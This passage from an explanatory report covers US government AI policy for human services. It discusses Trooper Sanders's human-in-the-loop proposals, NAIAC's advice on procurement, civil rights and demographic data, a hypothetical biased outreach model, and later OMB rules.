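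His main example of harm was Robodebt, an Australian program to recover welfare overpayments. The government compared people's benefit claims with their tax records, often by spreading a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The system would count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, even after she lost her job, and could bill her for a debt she did not owe. An official inquiry found gross inaccuracies, unreasonable demands on the accused and, in Sanders's summary, "lives lost."

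Sanders described Robodebt as AI, although it averaged income using simple arithmetic. The case is therefore weak evidence about machine learning, but it supports his point about staff. Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed suspicious payments by hand and contacted recipients to resolve discrepancies, a check the government largely removed.

Sanders wanted human services to adopt a principle from debates about autonomous weapons, keeping a "human in the loop." He thought AI could have more freedom in repetitive, low-risk tasks, but when it affected people's rights, safety or well-being, as in eligibility decisions, agencies should keep it on a "short, tightly controlled leash" and use it to assist human experts, not replace them. He also wanted agencies to involve frontline workers and benefit recipients in planning, and to make AI part of their overall strategy instead of leaving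 it to technical staff. He argued that leaders who boasted about catching cheats would encourage their staff to buy punitive software. In his view, preventing fraud also meant making sure eligible people got help without unwarranted suspicion.

Human review works only if the reviewer can disagree with the software. A caseworker with hundreds of files a day may approve whatever it suggests. Sanders acknowledged that it was an open question whether human control of weapons could keep up with the technology, but he did not discuss how much time or authority a caseworker would need to overrule the software.

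As chief executive, he also announced a project to test AI in human services with agencies, companies, unions, frontline workers and benefit recipients. In the undated announcement, *BDT Launches AI and Human Services Learning Hub*, he said he wanted anyone to be able to apply for benefits in under 20 minutes and get an answer within 24 hours. He thought AI could help frontline workers give advice and, under human control, automate parts of applications and renewals.

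Sanders discussed similar subjects in a video series for Benefits Data Trust. One guest was Karen Levy, the Cornell scholar who had spoken to NAIAC about workplace surveillance in 2022. According to Benefits Data Trust's *AI and the Future of Government Services*, he discussed President Biden's AI order with another guest, White House economic adviser Elizabeth Kelly. The topics listed for *AI's Potential in Public Services with Trooper Sanders*, an undated interview on the Regulating AI podcast, include bias across income groups and support for workers whose jobs AI might disrupt.

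### Buying AI

The federal government got more than half of the AI it used from commercial vendors, according to *AI's Procurement Challenge*, NAIAC's October 2023 recommendations. The government spent an estimated $3.3 billion on AI contracts in 2022, about 2.5 times as much as in 2017. But its main purchasing rules dated from 1984, and many officials who applied them knew too little about AI to recognize a misleading sales claim.

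NAIAC wanted each agency to make buying AI well a priority and to include the subject in its plans for a change of president. It suggested several methods:

- state the goal, and have vendors propose how to reach it and measure the results;
- test a product on the agency's own task, since a system that works well in one setting may fail in another;
- continue to monitor the system after purchase, with help from outside experts if necessary;
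- train purchasing officials and have them work with technical staff.

Agencies could also divide a large project into small contracts with several vendors. This would make them less dependent on any one company, although managing the contracts would take more work.

The committee returned to procurement in May 2024, having found that officials often did not use the flexibility they already had because they feared legal challenges from losing bidders or blame for wasting public money. *Provide Authority and Resources to Promote Responsible Procurement Innovation for AI* (2024) recommended giving at least three civilian agencies "other transaction authority," which lets an agency make agreements outside the normal purchasing rules. As of 2016, Congress had granted this authority to only 11 agencies. The Defense Department used it to award agreements for AI prototypes, typically within 30 to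 60 days.

These agreements can be exempt from rules that protect taxpayers, and they require less transparency. NAIAC therefore wanted each agency to use the authority alongside a procurement innovation lab, a team that helps officials try new ways of buying, records the results and shares them. The labs would need their own staff, because labs that relied on volunteers had less time and more turnover.

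Much of NAIAC's evidence for these methods concerned speed. For example, with help from the Department of Homeland Security's lab, the Food and Drug Administration awarded a software contract in 94 days, about half the usual time. A faster award doesn't show that the software worked better or treated people more fairly.

### Civil rights and acceptable risk

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework advises organizations to stop using an AI system when its risks are unacceptable, but it lets them decide which risks are unacceptable. The working group on Rights-Respecting AI, made up of the same four members who had called for a rights-based approach in the Year 1 report, wanted the government to base that decision on civil rights. In a paper for the committee's September 2023 meeting, Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2023) argued that civil rights were part of citizenship, so the government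 had to protect them when setting its risk tolerance.

The full NAIAC issued three recommendations the next month in *Implementing the NIST AI RMF with a Rights-Respecting Approach* (2023). It said agencies should set a tolerance for risk that meets civil rights standards and define, with examples, what algorithmic discrimination looks like in their own field. It also said regulators should have enough technical staff to investigate such discrimination, possibly in a special office within their civil rights divisions.

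In its first recommendation, NAIAC wrote that AI "cannot be used in ways that violate civil rights," but it also said agencies could use the best available technology to minimize the risk of a violation. If even the best system was too risky, an agency might choose not to use AI. NAIAC did not set a threshold for that decision, so two agencies could reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

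Many agencies also lacked the staff that the third recommendation called for. In a survey by GAO, Congress's auditing agency, 11 of 24 agencies reported a shortage of people with skills in civil rights and new technology. Eight of the 24 did not consider civil rights and civil liberties in their data policies or privacy compliance work.

Sanders was not in the group that drafted the rights proposal. In his August 2023 article, he recommended both NIST's framework and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as guides for human services agencies, but he did not discuss which should take priority if they conflicted.

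### Data for detecting discrimination

An agency needs some information about people's race to tell whether a system treats racial groups differently. In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to test AI that affects people's rights for significant performance differences between demographic groups. Many did not have the data. Of 25 agencies that had published racial equity plans, 21 cited this problem, according to NAIAC's *Data Challenges and Privacy Protections for Safeguarding Civil Rights in Government* (2024).

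The committee traced the shortage partly to two laws. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits the personal information agencies can collect and share, and agencies had usually not considered race necessary for running a program. The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980 requires a long review before an agency adds questions to a form. Until 2022, officials in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main federal food assistance program, sometimes recorded people's race by looking at them.

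Agencies had four main ways to get better data, each with a drawback:

- survey a random sample of people, although few may respond;
- add questions to application forms, which could discourage some eligible people from applying;
- link their records to another agency's data, which takes technical work and must comply with the Privacy Act;
- estimate race or ethnicity statistically from other information, which can introduce new errors.

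NAIAC asked OMB to consider simplifying its reviews and explaining when agencies could lawfully collect demographic data. It also suggested letting people decline to answer and putting a "firewall" between offices. With a firewall, one office studies the data, while the office that decides on benefits cannot see it.

The Safety, Trust, and Rights working group helped prepare the draft. The named contributors were Paula Goldman, Haven, Daniel Ho, Ashley Llorens, Christina Montgomery and O'Sullivan. Ho had co-written the main study the draft cited, and on the day the committee considered it he called collecting the data crucial, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Advisers Urge US Agencies to Fight Bias by Collecting Data* (2024). The draft was on the same agenda as the second procurement proposal and several texts on law enforcement, including one on field-testing police AI tools.

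NAIAC warned in a footnote that a later government could misuse data collected for a good purpose. That concern became more pressing in 2025, when the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency, gained access to personal data held by the federal government, including benefits applications. Data & Society (2025), which Haven led while on the committee, argued that this access broke federal law. A firewall between two offices gives little protection if senior officials can order both to hand over their records.

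### An illustration: outreach for food assistance

In a hypothetical case, a federal agency knows of 100,000 families who qualify for food assistance but have not enrolled, and it has enough staff to contact only 20,000. It buys a model that predicts which families are most likely to enroll if someone calls them. The vendor trained the model on data from earlier outreach, which was only in English.

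Of the 100,000 families, 30,000 are Hispanic. Many did not respond to the earlier messages because they could not read them, so the model gives these families low scores. It selects 2,000 Hispanic families and 18,000 others. About one in 15 Hispanic families will get a call, compared with about one in four of the rest.

If the agency followed the October 2023 procurement advice, it would ask vendors to increase enrollment without unfairly leaving groups out. It would test the model on the agency's own list before buying and check the results regularly afterwards. Under the May 2024 proposal, an agency with the new authority could try several models in a short pilot, but it would have to record and share what it learned.

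To follow the advice on rights, the agency would decide before launch how large a gap between groups it could accept. It would also describe possible discrimination in outreach, such as passing over a group because earlier messages to it were in the wrong language. If no available model met its standard, the agency could choose families at random or contact them in order of need.

The agency would find the gap only if it had data on ethnicity. Following the May 2024 data advice, it might survey a sample of families and send the answers to a separate office. That office would report the totals to the outreach team without revealing any family's ethnicity. The team could then send messages in Spanish and have the vendor retrain the model on the new responses.

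Sanders's concerns match much of this. In his 2022 speech, he asked who was missing from the data. Here, it is Spanish speakers who never had a fair chance to respond. He went further than the committee by asking agencies to involve frontline workers and recipients from the start. A caseworker who speaks Spanish might have seen the problem before anyone collected statistics. The committee was more specific about testing, setting limits and protecting data.

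His distinction between low-risk and high-risk tasks is harder to apply here. The model isn't used to determine eligibility, and a family that gets no call can still apply. But many people never learn that they are eligible, so a family that isn't called may miss the benefit. The risk would be clearer if the agency later used the same scores to look for fraud, which would come close to what Sanders criticized in Robodebt.

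### The July 2024 listening session

At the online session that Sanders attended on 10 July 2024, members heard from civil society groups. Vinhcent Le of the Greenlining Institute, which works on racial and economic justice, wanted agencies to report how they would carry out OMB's rules on AI risk. He said choosing a model involved complex tradeoffs between equity and efficiency. In the food assistance example, calling more Hispanic families might initially produce fewer enrollments per call. Le said agencies needed to make these decisions openly so that others could learn how to assess fairness.

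Amalea Smirniotopoulos of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund addressed that tradeoff more directly, suggesting the use of less discriminatory models even when they were slightly less effective. Maria Town, head of the American Association of People with Disabilities, wanted training data to include disabled people while protecting their privacy. She also called for guidelines to ensure human input in any AI tool that government used to make decisions, a position close to the one Sanders took in his 2023 article.

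Members then asked how to compare an AI tool with the process it replaces when nobody has measured how well the old process works. They also asked when an agency should get a waiver from OMB's safeguards. NAIAC's minutes do not name the questioners, so they do not show whether Sanders asked any questions.

### Federal rules since 2025

In April 2025, OMB replaced its March 2024 memo with M-25-21, which requires safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that serve as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including deciding eligibility for federal benefits. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their likely effects, monitor them, train the people who operate them, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. They must stop using a system that does not comply, unless their chief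 AI officer grants a waiver.

These requirements cover much of what Sanders asked for in 2023, including feedback from users and the public. The biggest change from NAIAC's advice is on equity. OMB dropped the specific requirement to test for differences between demographic groups, and President Trump revoked the two Biden orders on racial equity that the committee had cited in its data recommendation. Civil rights laws still apply, but agencies have less reason to collect the data that would show a gap like the one in the food assistance example.

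The rules on buying AI are closer to the committee's advice. In a second memo, M-25-22, OMB told agencies to avoid dependence on a single vendor and called for a shared online collection of purchasing advice for agencies. Sharing was still a problem a year later. Officials at all five organizations that GAO interviewed for a 2026 report had largely worked out on their own how to buy AI, according to the blog post *Federal Agencies Are Buying AI Fast—and Making Expensive Mistakes*. In December 2025, following a Trump order against "woke AI," OMB added rules requiring the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral.

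OMB's memos bind federal agencies, but states handle most applications for food assistance and Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes. Axios reported in *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that states are increasingly using AI to manage these programs and that advocates see little evidence of safeguards. An error could keep an eligible person from getting essential help.

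Sanders now works mainly on state policy. On 6 April 2026 he published *States are the Stewards of the People's Trust in AI* as president of the State AI Safety Roundtable, a nonprofit that supports state governments and civil society groups. He argued that the public would not trust AI without assurance that it was safe and that its developers and users could be held to account. He wanted states to use their spending, regulators and attorneys general as well as new laws, partly because legislation moves more slowly than the technology. For example, states finance and run much of Medicaid, so they can influence what health care companies demand from AI developers. The article covers AI across the economy and does not discuss the safeguards for benefits decisions that he proposed in 2023.
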